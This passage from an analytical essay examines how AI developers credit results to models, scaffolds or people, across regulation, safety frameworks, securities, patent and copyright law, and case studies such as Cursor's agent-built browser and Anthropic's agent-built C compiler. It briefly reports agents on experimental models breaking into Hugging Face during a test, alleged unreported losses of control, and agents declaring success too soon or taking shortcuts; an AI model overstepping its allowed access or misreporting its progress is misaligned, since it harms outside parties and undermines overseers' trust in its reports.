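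New York's version is nearly identical but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same 10^26 definition and the same rule on false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also expressly preserves a large developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. That could be a customer's scaffold, a stolen password or an operator who turned off the safeguards. A record of who contributed what is therefore valuable to both sides, though the clause doesn't guarantee that the defence will succeed.

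### Who gets the blame for an attack

When a result is harmful, the question becomes who or what to blame. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General rejects talk of "rogue" AI and blames the company's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

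The attack looks like a research problem that the whole industry shares if an unpredictable model caused it, but more like one company's negligence if the cause was a badly built test environment. OpenAI therefore has a reason to emphasise the model, even though the model's abilities are what make the event alarming.

That emphasis also creates legal risk. California argues that the attack was foreseeable partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A developer's claims about its model's hacking ability can become evidence that it knew of the danger, and the stronger those claims are, the harder it is to explain why nobody expected the model to hack something.

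The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which don't depend on the size of a model. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of profits, and court orders changing the company's practices. It also reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. These are one side's claims in a new case. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

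### Safety frameworks and the qualifications in a claim

A developer may save money and time if its model stays below the thresholds in its safety framework. These thresholds often specify who is using the model and how much help the model gets. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated biological and chemical capability "High" if a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Its "Critical" level for cybersecurity included a model that could use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention.

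The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework put more weight on consequences. Its cybersecurity threshold depended on whether a model gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

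Because the frameworks are worded differently, the same excuse works better under one than under another. Saying that an expert had to guide the model is a good defense when a threshold concerns novices, but a much weaker one under Google DeepMind's test, since helping experts can also add a great deal of expected harm.

Suppose a developer's model produces a working attack on a hardened web server. The company explains that an expert suggested which function to examine, that the model ran in a special scaffold, and that the testers had turned off its safeguards. The expert's hint matters under OpenAI's Critical threshold, which excludes human intervention. The testers can repeat the run without the hint to see whether the attack still works. The scaffold doesn't disqualify the result, because the threshold covers models with tools. Turning off the safeguards doesn't make the model less capable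 either, though the safeguards may affect how much risk remains once the company releases the model with them on.

All three developers wrote testing rules to keep such excuses from deciding the outcome. OpenAI was to run its evaluations with the best scaffolds then available and a version of the model that rarely refused. Anthropic said it would test models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and would consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to realistic attackers. Google DeepMind aimed to add scaffolding so that its tests reflected the systems others would probably build with the model. A METR template for safety frameworks (2025) also requires state-of-the-art elicitation so that developers don't underestimate their models.

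These rules make a deliberately weak test harder to defend, but they leave the developer to decide what counts as a realistic attacker. That judgement can go out of date, because once someone publishes an expert's scaffold, people who download it may no longer need an expert to get the same ability from the model. A developer whose model stayed below a threshold because the scaffold was rare should test again when it becomes common.

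The developers revise these documents, so the relevant version is the one in force when the company made its claim. Anthropic's third version, introduced in February 2026, relies more on regular reports in which the company argues how large the overall risk is. SB 53 makes changes easier to follow by requiring large developers to publish material revisions, with reasons, within 30 days. But it also lets the state penalise a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. This gives the company a reason to write vague thresholds, since precise ones are easier to break.

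### Hidden human work

US securities law regulates what companies tell investors, whether or not the product contains a frontier model, so crediting AI with work that people did is risky. Two cases from 2025 illustrate this risk.

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on almost any website after a single tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that AI made the purchases without human intervention except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors, many of them in the Philippines, completed the purchases by hand. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a parallel civil case.

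Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that Presto had failed to disclose that all the units it first deployed ran on another company's technology. After switching to its own technology, Presto claimed to have eliminated the need for human order-taking, although most orders still needed help from people, including workers abroad. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine.

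Presto's first omission resembles Cursor's silence about Kimi, but Presto was a listed company making statements to shareholders, and the SEC also considered its claim about human work. The legal test is whether a misleading statement would matter to a reasonable investor. Investors in Nate were paying for software that could serve more customers without hiring more people, so the contractors' role was central to the business. Leaving out that an engineer picked the archive program in the bug hunt would rarely matter as much, though it could if the company were telling investors that its product chose targets by itself.

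A company can remove most of this danger by saying plainly that people do part of the work. Doing so may also lower its valuation, so its commercial and legal incentives conflict.

### Patents and copyright

Patent and copyright law reward human contribution. In the United States, only a person can be an inventor. The Patent and Trademark Office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool, comparable to laboratory equipment. Under this guidance, a person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The guidance replaced a 2024 version that applied the test for joint inventors to a person's contribution alongside an AI's.

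So a scientist can use a model heavily and still be the inventor. But if the company announces that the model came up with the idea unaided, a competitor challenging the patent will want to quote the announcement. Naming the model as inventor doesn't help, because the patent office will reject the application. Only some AI results raise this problem, since nobody can patent a theorem as such.

Copyright depends on authorship, so who wrote what matters more. Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture with a machine named as its sole author, and a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office had concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, generally don't give a person enough control to be the author of the output. People can still claim what they wrote themselves, their creative selection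 and arrangement of the output, and sufficiently creative changes to it. When they register a work, they must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than minimal.

A company that advertises how much of its code a model writes is therefore describing code it may be unable to protect by copyright. It can still keep the code secret, which may be why the possible loss of copyright doesn't seem to discourage such advertising.

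### One agent described in three ways

The bug hunt can show how these rules interact. Suppose a US company with revenue above $500 million trained the model, using more than 10^26 operations, and also built the scaffold. While looking for flaws, the system devises a new way to check archives for false lengths and writes a program that does it. The company wants to sell the program and is choosing among three headlines for the same facts.

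| Rule | "Our model did it" | "Our security product did it" | "Our engineer did it with AI help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supports a finding that the model has a high-impact ability | Draws attention to the duties for systems, but the model's duties remain | Changes neither set of duties |
| SB 53 | Invites the question whether a new or modified model needs a transparency report | Suggests no new report, if only the scaffold changed | Suggests no new report, if the model is unchanged |
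| Safety framework | Counts towards a threshold for hacking | Also counts if the threshold covers models with tools | May fall short if the threshold excludes human intervention |
| Securities law | Risky if people did an important part | Risky if hidden workers or another firm's model did | Risky if the engineer did little and investors care |
| Patent on the method | Weakens the claim that a person conceived it | Leaves open who conceived it | Supports the engineer's claim, if it is true |
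| Copyright in the program | Weak for code that the model wrote | Leaves open who wrote it | Covers what the engineer wrote, and any creative selection or changes |

The headline about the engineer looks the safest, with lighter duties and stronger rights, but it is the least useful for selling the model or the product. If she only chose the archive program and read the results, the headline is misleading, and a patent naming her as the inventor of the checking method could be invalid.

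The company could describe the work differently to different audiences. Its sales page might credit the model, its safety report might stress the engineer's guidance, and its patent application might name her as the inventor. All three can be accurate if they cover different parts of the work. For example, the engineer might have thought of the checking method after the model found the flaws. But if all three describe the same step, at least one needs correcting. An outsider can easily compare the documents, and a contradiction between them is better evidence than a guess about the company's motives.

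### Whether developers respond to these rules

The texts show what a developer would gain from a particular attribution. They don't show that any developer chose its words for that reason, and there is little other evidence that one did.

Enforcement has begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Companies under that scrutiny probably have lawyers read their announcements, but it is unclear whether the lawyers change who gets the credit.

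SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic received in revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the penalty is unlikely to outweigh the value of a good headline. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its revenue, which would be about $490 million for that half-year alone. If the law affects attributions at all, the effect should therefore appear first in documents that the EU's AI Office reads.

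The few relevant cases don't suggest that developers simply choose the attribution with the lightest duties. Cursor emphasised its own training even though the Commission's test gave it a reason to do the opposite. But that was in March, before enforcement began, and the company may not have considered the test. OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra models the highest cybersecurity rating in its framework, "Critical", when a company intent on avoiding duties would have looked for reasons not to. OpenAI also decided not to claim the Millennium Prize for its Navier–Stokes result, which shows that developers don't always take the credit available to them.

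A better test would compare how the same companies described similar results before and after 2 August 2026, or before and after a model came close to a threshold. If legal incentives matter, mentions of experts and special scaffolds should become more common near the threshold in safety documents, but not in advertisements. The same pattern could also appear because the models needed more help on harder tests. Internal drafts would be more direct evidence. California has subpoenaed OpenAI's records, but complains that the company has so far supplied mostly public information and redacted messages.

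## Reading the announcement: claims about software agents

After predicting which attribution would suit the claimant, a reader can use the announcement to work out what the claimant ran, mostly by filling in a list and noting the blanks. Each blank is something to check before accepting the headline's account of what deserves the credit, though it isn't a sign of bad faith.

### What a full disclosure would contain

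Zhang and colleagues, who argue that the scaffold often affects an agent's score more than the choice of model does, propose a standard form for disclosing it. Developers would publish a "Harness Card" with every benchmark result, describing the scaffold under seven headings:

- Execution: where the agent runs, which files and networks it can reach, and how many steps and how much time it gets.
- Tool: which tools it has, how the scaffold describes them, and what the model sees when one fails.
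- Context: how much text the model sees at once, and how the scaffold shortens, retrieves or stores the rest.
- Scheduling: when the agent retries, delegates, goes back or stops.
- Observability: which logs survive, and whether anyone can audit a failure afterwards.
- Verification: how the scaffold checks outputs, runs tests and detects that something has gone wrong.
- Governance: what the agent may do without permission, and where a person has to approve.

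The card can be short, and Zhang and colleagues fit one of their own scaffolds into seven lines. For example, the agent gets 50 steps of up to 120 seconds each, and the model sees at most 32,000 tokens at a time, with older steps summarised. Each line could change a score, as when an agent that would have finished on step 60 fails because of the 50-step limit.

The published test costs also vary in ways that are hard to predict. With the model GLM-5.1, the most elaborate scaffold cost about 70% more to run than the simplest one, but with GPT-5.4 it cost about a third less.

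The card suits benchmarks, where someone else has chosen the tasks and a script marks the answers. In a demonstration, the developer usually does both, so a reader also needs to ask about hints, discarded attempts and human help. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not stop developers from picking whichever scaffold makes them look best. The checklist below adds the items missing from the card.

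| Item | What to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name and checkpoint, and any other company's model underneath | Versions differ in ability, and outsiders may be unable to get the one that did the work |
| Scaffold | Its name, what it does between calls to the model, and whether others can use it | The same model can score much higher in another scaffold |
| Tools | Internet access, checkers and existing programs that do the same job | A tool may supply the answer or show when the answer is right |
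| Hints | Instructions, specifications, examples, and files that someone pointed out | A hint can remove the hardest step |
| Attempts and selection | The number of runs, and who or what picked the one reported | A rare success looks routine if nobody mentions the failures |
| Compute and cost | Tokens, agents, hours and money | A larger budget may explain the result, and a buyer may not be able to afford it |
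| Human interventions | Anything people changed after the first start, including between runs | The agent may have worked alone only in the last run |
| Failures | What the system still can't do, and which earlier designs didn't work | Failures show where the ability ends |
| Baseline | The same task with an older model, a simpler scaffold or a person | Without one, nobody can tell what the new part added |

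### "The model" and "our system": Grok 4's two scores

An announcement that omits the scaffold can hide a large difference in scores, as an example from 2025 shows. According to figures that Zhang and colleagues collected, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, when it ran in SWE-agent, a publicly available scaffold. It scored 72–75% in xAI's own scaffold.

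A statement that "the model scores 75%" would omit which scaffold the model ran in, a choice that changes the score by 13 to 16 points. Research papers often present gains of two to four points as real advances. Anyone who compared xAI's figure with a rival's score in SWE-agent would have been comparing the scaffolds as much as the models.

A buyer should use the score for the scaffold it plans to run, since neither score is the true one. The scaffold's design may not account for the whole difference between the scores, because xAI's version may have had more attempts or a larger budget. The next step is to find the number of attempts and the budget behind each score.

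In PSI's announcement, "our system" includes Anthropic's model as well as PSI's own work, so readers can't tell from the phrase how well the system would perform with a weaker model.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Anthropic's account of a demonstration in February 2026 omits far less. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The resulting 100,000-line compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

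Carlini, who works at Anthropic, names the model (Claude Opus 4.6) and prints the scaffold's central loop, which restarts Claude Code whenever a session ends. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by writing a small text file, so that two agents wouldn't do the same job. No agent managed the others. The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. It used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens.

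He is just as open about his own work. "Most of my effort went into designing the environment around Claude," he writes. He set some of the design requirements, found good test suites, wrote programs to check the results, and added tests when he saw the agents make mistakes. Near the end, the agents kept breaking features that already worked, so he set up automatic checks to prevent this.

Carlini's largest intervention came when the agents reached the Linux kernel. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. He had GCC, a compiler that people have developed over decades, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and left the rest to Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in Claude's share, and swapping more files back to GCC narrowed it down. This let the agents work on different bugs at once. A team writing a compiler for a new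 language would have no GCC to compare against, so it shouldn't expect the same speed.

"Autonomously" accurately describes a single session, in which the agents chose their own tasks and wrote code without anyone watching. It is misleading for the project as a whole, because Carlini changed the agents' environment when they got stuck.

He also calls the compiler a "clean-room implementation" because Claude had no internet access. Programmers normally use that term for software written by people who haven't seen the original's code. A model trained on large amounts of public code has very probably seen GCC's source code.

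Carlini also lists the compiler's failures. It still relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that stage is over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it produces are slower than those GCC produces with every GCC optimisation switched off. He tried hard to fix several such problems but did not fully succeed.

Carlini uses earlier models as a baseline. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but it couldn't compile any large real project. This is decent evidence that the newer model mattered. It would be stronger if he had stated whether Opus 4.5 also had 16 agents, the GCC comparison and $20,000 to spend.

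Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation", as quoted by Simon Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner concluded that AI now automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. His conclusion is consistent with Carlini's description of how he spent his own time.

Later coverage left out much of this. For example, the full headline of Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* ends "With Zero Human Input".

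### "From scratch": Cursor's web browser

Three weeks earlier, Cursor had published a demonstration that left outsiders to work out many of the missing details. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor engineer Wilson Lin reported that hundreds of agents had run for close to a week, "building a web browser from scratch", and written over a million lines of code. Planning agents divided up the work, worker agents carried it out, and a judge agent decided whether to continue.

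Readers on the forum Hacker News looked up which existing software the browser used. One of them, nindalf, found html5ever and cssparser, components of an older browser engine called Servo, and rquickjs, which connects a program to an existing JavaScript engine. He or she concluded that the agents had merely repackaged Servo. Another commenter objected that the browser used Servo's parts for only a few jobs, such as splitting HTML into pieces and matching style rules, and that most of the page layout code was new.

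Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, accepted that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts. He suggested that "from scratch" might reasonably allow any library that other major browsers also use. That definition would permit HarfBuzz, which arranges letters into text, but probably not Taffy, which the agents used for two common types of page layout. Most readers would have taken "from scratch" to exclude both. They can learn little from the phrase until the author lists what the project borrowed.

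The agents had made most of these choices. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that he had never specified how much they should write themselves. One agent pulled in the JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for other agents to finish the browser's own. This makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, since Lin may not have known everything that was in the code when he announced it. It is also a reason to check a million lines of machine-written code before announcing them.

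People also disputed whether the browser worked at all. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the critic embedding-shapes (2026) went back through 100 saved versions of the code and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor hadn't pointed to a version that did.

The test was fair, but it covered less of the project than it seems to. Lin later wrote that the system had peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour, so 100 versions could represent as little as six minutes of work. He had also let agents save code with small errors, because requiring perfect code had slowed the work. He merged a newer version that fixed the build problems. By 23 January he could show Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN, slowly and with JavaScript off.

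The agents were autonomous in the sense that, as Lin told Willison, nobody can steer a run once it has started, only stop it. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were working at once. But the project lasted about three weeks and included many runs, and Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* explains that his team changed the instructions along the way. The first version had settled on a design that could never have grown into a full browser, and for a later run the team listed libraries that the agents must not use. People also supplied reference images to compare the agents' pages with, and the official specifications for web languages. During the week-long run, the agents made "the vast majority of the commits" (saved changes), but not all.

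Lin describes the failed designs in detail. Twenty agents with equal roles and one shared coordination file worked only as fast as one to three agents. A later version with a single lead agent sometimes stopped working or declared success too soon. A reader who knew only about the final run would miss how much human effort went into finding a scaffold that worked.

Cursor did not publish a cost, though Lin mentions "trillions of tokens" across its experiments. The trade publication R&D World describes his token budget as essentially unlimited.

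The best baseline came from the critic, embedding-shapes, who within two weeks of the announcement had used a single agent to write a small browser in three days (Willison, 2026, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*). Both browsers were written in the programming language Rust. The small one had 20,000 lines of code, against about 1.6 million in Cursor's, and used no outside Rust libraries. It probably does much less than Cursor's browser was meant to do, but it shows that drawing simple pages doesn't take thousands of agents and that line count is a poor measure of what those agents achieved.

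Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla developer quoted in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, was impressed that the agents could manage so much code, but called the result "definitely not a good browser engine". So the interesting result was the agents' coordination, which is what Lin says he was studying.

The two companies described the cause differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 powered the project, and Bill Chen, an engineer there, told Goldman that the result came from "pushing forward the boundaries of model capabilities" (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026). Lin wrote, "The harness and models matter, but the prompts matter more." Each credited something his own company had supplied, as you would expect from their commercial incentives. But Lin also reported that GPT-5.2 was much better at long tasks than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop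 early and take shortcuts. A company interested only in promoting its scaffold would have had no reason to mention that.

### "Wrote 90% of the code": company-wide figures

Announcements about a whole company's work are harder to check because outsiders can't see the code. The main figures from autumn 2026 measure quite different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who rated it | What people still did |
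|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: over 90% in September | Contributions to the company's code that Claude wrote | Anthropic | Directed the work and reviewed it |
| Anthropic: 26% in August | AI research and development work that Claude led | Anthropic's own models | Supervised all of it |
| OpenAI: 46% in October | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents completed unaided, out of those handed to them | OpenAI, as an estimate | Chose which tasks to hand over, and dealt with the failures |

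The first figure comes from Anthropic's application to list its shares. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the amended application also states that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae's October 2026 report on the filing adds that engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing code line by line.

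The percentage of code that a model wrote doesn't show who worked out what to write. Suppose an engineer spends a morning working out why a program fails, explains the fix to Claude, receives 200 lines and rewrites 10 of them. Claude wrote 95% of the code, but the engineer did most of the thinking. If Claude had found the fault by itself, the percentage would be the same.

The two Anthropic figures also seem inconsistent. If total output is 45 times the 2024 level and people write 10% of it, each engineer now writes 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, when people presumably still wrote most of the code. That's hard to believe. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as they did then, their share would be about 2% and Claude's about 98%. Perhaps "over 90%" means well over 90%, or the company measures shares and volumes in different units. Either way, 45 times the code can't mean 45 times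 the useful work, because some of it will be tests, duplicates and code that is soon replaced.

Anthropic's earlier figures don't form a clean trend with these. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production software in May, up from single digits when Claude Code launched in February 2025. PitchBook reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but measures it against 2021 to 2024 rather than 2024 alone, so plotting 8 and then 45 on one line would mix two baselines.

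Headlines change the meaning further. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) describes the company's code as Claude's. This suggests that the model is building itself, which the filing's figure doesn't support. A model consists mostly of numbers learned in training, which nobody writes.

Anthropic's 26% figure is closer to what people want to know, because leading research involves more than typing. The company published the estimate in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, which put the February figure at under 1%. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) explains that Claude took part in over 90% of the work but reached a level called "AL4" in only 26% of tasks. The same survey could therefore have produced a headline of either 26% or over 90%.

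The weakness is that Anthropic's models did the rating. A model may rate work that resembles its own too highly, and a new version may grade differently, which would change the trend even if the work stayed the same. Having people regrade a random sample without seeing the model's ratings would show how much this matters.

OpenAI published its 46% in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), up from 23% in March. Researchers choose which tasks make up the denominator, and over seven months they probably learned which ones were worth giving to the agents. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If researchers handed over equal numbers of those two tasks, the average would be 52%. If three quarters were monitoring, it would be 65.5%, without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing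 the breakdown and the cost, which was $2,400 a day at list prices for the median researcher.

None of these figures separates the model's contribution from the scaffold's. They measure what each company's systems did when used by people who know them unusually well, so another company that buys the same model shouldn't expect the same percentages.

### Comparing what a developer tells different audiences

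A contradiction between a developer's documents, like the one imagined for the bug hunt, is better evidence of an incentive at work than any single document.

To make the comparison, a reader first picks one model version and one result, then collects what the developer published about it. The launch post is written for customers and the press. The system card, a technical report that laboratories publish with a new model, usually has more about test conditions and safeguards. In a securities filing, the company tells investors what it expects to earn and what could go wrong. In court papers, the developer's own answers and sworn statements are useful, but the complaint shows only how the opponent describes the work. For instance, a reader could compare OpenAI's answer to California's complaint with what the company has told customers about the same models' hacking ability.

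For each document, the reader notes the date, the author and what gets credit for which step. This will resolve some contradictions, because the documents turn out to describe different versions of the model. Any that remain are stronger evidence if they match the reader's prediction.

Readers shouldn't automatically trust a filing over other sources, because no regulator has checked its claims. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

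Cursor described its browser to several audiences within weeks, so the accounts can be compared. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, announced on X, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor". A commenter in a discussion started by embedding-shape contrasted this with the blog post, which seemed much more conservative. Lin stressed prompts when addressing engineers, and described the borrowed libraries and the failed designs. When Cursor offered its long-running agents to paying customers, it credited a "custom harness" with overcoming the limitations of leading models, according to the summary in Plushcap's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*.

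Cursor's own product gets more of the credit when there is something to sell, as its incentives would lead us to expect. But I consider this modest evidence. Truell and Lin have different habits. Lin's fullest account came after the critics had done their checking, so he may have been correcting the record rather than adjusting to a new audience. The blog post also used "from scratch", so the exaggeration wasn't limited to social media. And Truell told the general public that the browser only "kind of works", while the blog post left readers to find that out.

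In a one-line summary reproduced by skybrian (2026) in *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes*, Anthropic said it gave Opus 4.6 the job of building a C compiler "and then (mostly) walked away". In his full account, Carlini describes writing new tests and a new checking system partway through the project. People who read only the summary will give the model more credit than people who read the full account. That helps to sell models, though anyone shortening a long story would also leave out details like these.

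The 90% and 26% figures measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic changed its attribution. Investors have a reason to care about both. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models would improve its models. The same ability could bring stricter duties under Anthropic's safety framework, so a company tailoring its message might play it down outside the prospectus. Anthropic doesn't seem to have done so. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company considers itself close to a threshold of drastically faster progress and regards the acceleration as "imminent".

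## Measuring the model's share and the scaffold's share

An announcement can reveal that a model ran in an unusual scaffold, but to measure how much the scaffold added, someone has to run the system again with one part changed. The two explanations of Cursor's browser, for instance, predict different results. If GPT-5.2 was the main cause, an older model should do much worse with the same prompts. If the prompts were the main cause, GPT-5.2 should do much worse with the ones Cursor tried first.

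### Fixed-scaffold and crossed comparisons

A fixed-scaffold comparison runs several models in one scaffold, with the same tasks, tools and limits. It is a fair way to rank models for people who will use that scaffold, but the ranking may not hold in another one. It also can't show what the scaffold contributes, because the scaffold never changes. LangChain's test changed the scaffold but used only one model, so it can't show whether other models would gain as much.

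In a crossed comparison, testers run every model in every scaffold. The smallest version uses an old and a new model and an old and a new scaffold, which gives four scores. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the disclosure form for scaffolds, advise testers to use the same task order, computing environment, marking script, model settings and stopping rules throughout. The four scores then show what the new model adds in each scaffold, what the new scaffold adds to each model, and whether the gain from the new model depends on the scaffold.

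Cost isn't a good reason to skip this test on ordinary benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 software repair tasks, twice, for about $216. But the test is expensive for large projects. Repeating Carlini's $20,000 compiler project with four combinations of model and scaffold would cost about $80,000, with only one run per combination.

### How the order of the upgrades changes the credit

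Suppose a developer releases a new model and a new scaffold together, and an evaluator tests all four combinations.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 |
| New model | 60 | 65 |

The score rose 25 points, from 40 to 65. If the developer changes the model first, the model adds 20 points (40 to 60) and the scaffold adds 5. If the developer changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 15 points (40 to 55) and the model adds 10.

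The totals differ because the two upgrades overlap. Perhaps the new scaffold makes the agent test its work before submitting, which the old model never did and the new model does unprompted. The interaction is 65 − 60 − 55 + 40 = −10, so the two upgrades together add 10 points less than the sum of what each adds alone. Because the interaction is negative, whichever part changes first looks more valuable, unlike in the bug hunt, where the interaction was positive and the part that changed second looked more valuable.

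One solution is to average the two orders. The model gets (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 points and the scaffold gets (15 + 5) / 2 = 10. This is the simplest case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It treats both parts alike, and the shares add up to 25. But it splits the overlap equally, and the four scores don't show that an equal split is right.

A claimant can therefore choose the order of the changes that gives it the most credit. A laboratory can report that its new model raised the score from 40 to 60 and that work on the scaffold then added 5 points, which gives the model 80% of the gain. A scaffold company can report that its software raised the score from 40 to 55 with the old model, which gives the scaffold 60% of the same gain. Both reports are accurate, though the shares add up to 140%.

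The laboratory can claim the credit without reporting the 55, and the scaffold company can do the same without reporting the 60. A reader who sees only three of the four scores should ask for the fourth.

The most useful order depends on what the reader already has. For a buyer who already runs the new scaffold, the new model adds 10 points, whatever order the developer worked in. A buyer who has the old scaffold and doesn't plan to replace it can expect the new model to add 20.

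### Dividing up the variation

With ten models and ten scaffolds there is no single "before" and "after", so researchers ask how much of the variation among all the scores goes with each part. They treat each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

A model's effect is its average score across all scaffolds minus the overall average, and a scaffold's effect is its average score across all models minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of a pair's average score after subtracting the overall average and both effects. Each term's share of the variation is the sum of its squares over all runs.

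In the example, the overall average is 55. The model effects are −7.5 and +7.5, the scaffold effects are −5 and +5, and the interaction is 2.5 points up or down in every cell. Summed over the four cells, the squared effects are 225 for the model, 100 for the scaffold and 25 for the interaction, or 64%, 29% and 7% of the total. The model's share of the variation is larger than its 60% share of the gain because squaring increases the larger effect's share. A headline that reports shares of variance can therefore make a moderate difference between the model and the scaffold look very large.

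If each model-scaffold pair runs only once, the calculation includes run-to-run noise in the interaction between model and scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) avoided this by running five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and run-to-run noise for 18%. On complex data tasks that the agents rarely completed, noise accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

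### The case that scaffolds matter more

Zhang and colleagues limit their case for the scaffold to long tasks and models of similar ability. On SWE-bench Pro, the scores of six leading models differed by at most 4.9 percentage points in one standardised scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about twice as much, 9.5 points, when it was moved from that scaffold to Claude Code.

This comparison is lopsided because the six models were all near the top of the field, which keeps their range small, and the model's own developer built one of the two scaffolds. The scores also come from Morph, which has tools to sell. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a search agent called WarpGrep reversed the order of two models on the same benchmark, which they take as a sign of interaction. But WarpGrep added 2.1 to 2.2 points to each model's score, so if both models had it, they could have swapped places only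 if they started within about 0.1 points of each other.

Their own experiment is better evidence. They chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which had nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and ran them in three scaffolds. The first was a bare loop that never retried a failed tool call. The second shortened the context, simplified the tools and retried failed calls. The third also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the first scaffold to the third raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while models in the same scaffold differed by only 2.5 to 5 points.

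Scaffold variance averaged 7.8 times model variance. Variance is measured in squared points, so the scaffold's spread in points was closer to three times the model's. Applying the formula above to Zhang and colleagues' nine average scores attributes 88% of the variance to the scaffold, 3% to the model and 9% to interaction and noise combined. The result is real, but the design made it likely because the models were as similar as possible and the scaffolds were deliberately different. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the ratio is universal.

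*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace published the hypotheses and plan before collecting data, which makes it much harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct, a simple loop, and 84% in a scaffold that gave planning, acting and reviewing to separate roles.

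That 28-point swing excludes attempts that hit a fault in how Anthropic's service reported web-page errors. If those attempts count as failures, the largest gap for Opus is 14 points. The fault arose when agents fetched web pages, so the excluded attempts may not be typical, and the true gap is probably between the two figures.

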